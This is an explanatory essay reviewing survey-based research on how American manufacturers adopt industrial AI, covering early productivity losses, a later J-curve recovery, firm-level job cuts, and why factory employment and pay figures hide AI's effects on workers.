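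*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of plant managers and found that 22.8 per cent of American plants used some AI in 2021. That is more than four times the share of manufacturers that reported using it in production in 2025. The plant survey asked about specific uses and technologies, such as equipment maintenance and machine vision, so a manager who would answer no to a general question about AI might remember a camera that inspects parts. None of these surveys measures how many valves, robots or production lines run under learned control.

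Companies seldom report that AI has replaced people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Census survey of all sectors from November 2025 to January 2026. Two-thirds of users relied on AI only to augment tasks, and 2 per cent of firms reported cutting jobs because of it. Firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report cuts. After accounting for those two factors, the researchers found no significant link between cuts and workers' use of AI for their own tasks. This fits the idea that companies cut jobs when they reorganise their work, though it is only a correlation.

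The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that, in the survey's national results, 10.1 per cent of companies that used AI had replaced an employee's task with it, while 16.1 per cent had replaced software or equipment. Industrial AI can also replace software. The cooling controller BCOOLER, for instance, mostly took over decisions from a program that followed Trane's written rules, rather than from a person.

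These percentages are shares of companies, so a company that cuts 1,000 jobs counts the same as one that cuts a single job. When the survey asked what AI had done to tasks, software and equipment, about half of the AI-using companies chose "none of the above". Many of them may therefore have no clear idea of what effect AI has had.

### Early losses at American plants

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on productivity and jobs in factories. It combines Census surveys with production and employment records for about 28,500 plants in 2021 and, separately, about 55,000 companies between 2012 and 2021. It scores each plant by how many kinds of AI the plant used, from sales forecasting to AI-enabled robots.

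The researchers first compared plants of similar size, industry, equipment, management and other software. A plant whose AI score was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between plants) was 1.33 per cent less productive, meaning that it produced less from the same labour, equipment and other inputs.

Plants that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that surveys don't record, so the researchers also looked for something that affected AI use but had no other effect on productivity. They used whether the plant's manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants without this barrier scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their labour productivity was about 6 per cent lower. If the whole difference in productivity is due to AI, a full standard deviation of AI use would reduce labour productivity by about 54 per cent and output relative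 to all inputs by 44 per cent.

Scaling up from 0.083 to 1 multiplies the estimated effect by 12, along with any error in it. If plants with AI expertise were 2 per cent less productive for some unrelated reason, that alone would look like a loss of more than 20 per cent. McElheran and colleagues checked for this at workshops that make small custom orders and at single-plant companies, where plants with the expertise did not use more AI. Those plants were not significantly less productive either, which supports the method. Even so, the 44 per cent applies only to plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise, about 3 per cent of the sample, and not to the average factory.

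When the researchers followed the same companies from 2012 to 2017, they found that productivity fell by about 2 per cent for each standard deviation increase in AI use. Three methods therefore show an initial fall in productivity, and two of them give an estimate of 1 to 2 per cent.

Later results were better. Between 2017 and 2021, employment grew by about 0.8 per cent more at companies with an AI score one standard deviation higher, while manufacturing as a whole was losing jobs. Sales and labour productivity also grew slightly faster. The researchers call this fall and recovery a J-curve. However, the figures exclude companies that did not survive to 2021, and the researchers acknowledge that the later gains are less certain than the early losses.

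Plants at least 25 years old lost the most productivity after adopting AI. The researchers estimate that AI led these plants to drop some established management practices, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure they knew the production targets. This could explain about half of the loss. Workers often notice problems that managers and sensors miss, so a plant that stops asking them may lose that information before its AI can provide anything as good.

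The plants in the 44 per cent estimate also cut jobs and acquired more robots. The robots may have caused some of the job losses, and they could have been ordinary machines replaying taught positions. The AI score includes AI-enabled robots, so the study can't separate the effect of learned control from that of robots in general. The study also had no data on individual workers, so it can't show whether the people who lost their jobs were operators, or whether they found work elsewhere.

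All of these data predate ChatGPT and the recent vision-language-action models for robots. Newer systems may be easier to install, which would reduce the early losses, but they can also do more of what people do, which could increase job losses.

### What the job figures can't show

American factories have recently added jobs, according to official figures. *November Jobs Report* (Smith, 2026) reports a gain of 13,000 factory jobs in November 2026, when the economy as a whole lost 6,000. The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026), citing the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports a total gain of 117,000 since a low in December 2025.

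In *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, the economist Menzie Chinn (2026) has doubts about this recovery in manufacturing employment and points out that figures from the payroll company ADP are almost flat. Even in the official series, the number of production workers has barely recovered, which suggests that manufacturers mostly hired managers, engineers and office staff. Automation could produce this pattern, but so could weak orders or many new factories that are still hiring engineers.

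Any job losses from industrial AI would be hard to spot in these totals. If plants that use AI in production employ 5 per cent of American factory workers, and AI has removed 5 per cent of those jobs, the loss would be 0.25 per cent of more than 12 million jobs, or about 30,000. That is a quarter of the official gain since December 2025, and smaller than the gap between the official figures and ADP's.

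Average pay can be misleading too. If a plant has two operators on £30,000 and two engineers on £60,000, the average is £45,000. If one operator retires and the plant doesn't fill the post, the average rises to £50,000, though nobody has had a raise. To find out whether AI raises or lowers operators' pay, researchers would have to follow the same people over several years and know which plants had adopted AI.

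Asking people directly also has problems. EIG (2026), an American policy research group, notes that workers may not know that their software contains AI, and that two users may rely on it for very different shares of their tasks. People's expectations also depend on their position. Allen cites research in which senior managers predicted larger productivity gains and fewer jobs than workers did.

A survey could better measure whether industrial AI replaces workers or assists them by asking plants which decisions moved from operators to closed-loop control during the year, whether the new controller was learned or programmed, and how operators' hours changed. It would also need to ask about jobs that companies left unfilled after someone retired. The Census Bureau already collects data from plants on AI, robots and employment, so it could add these questions to its existing surveys.
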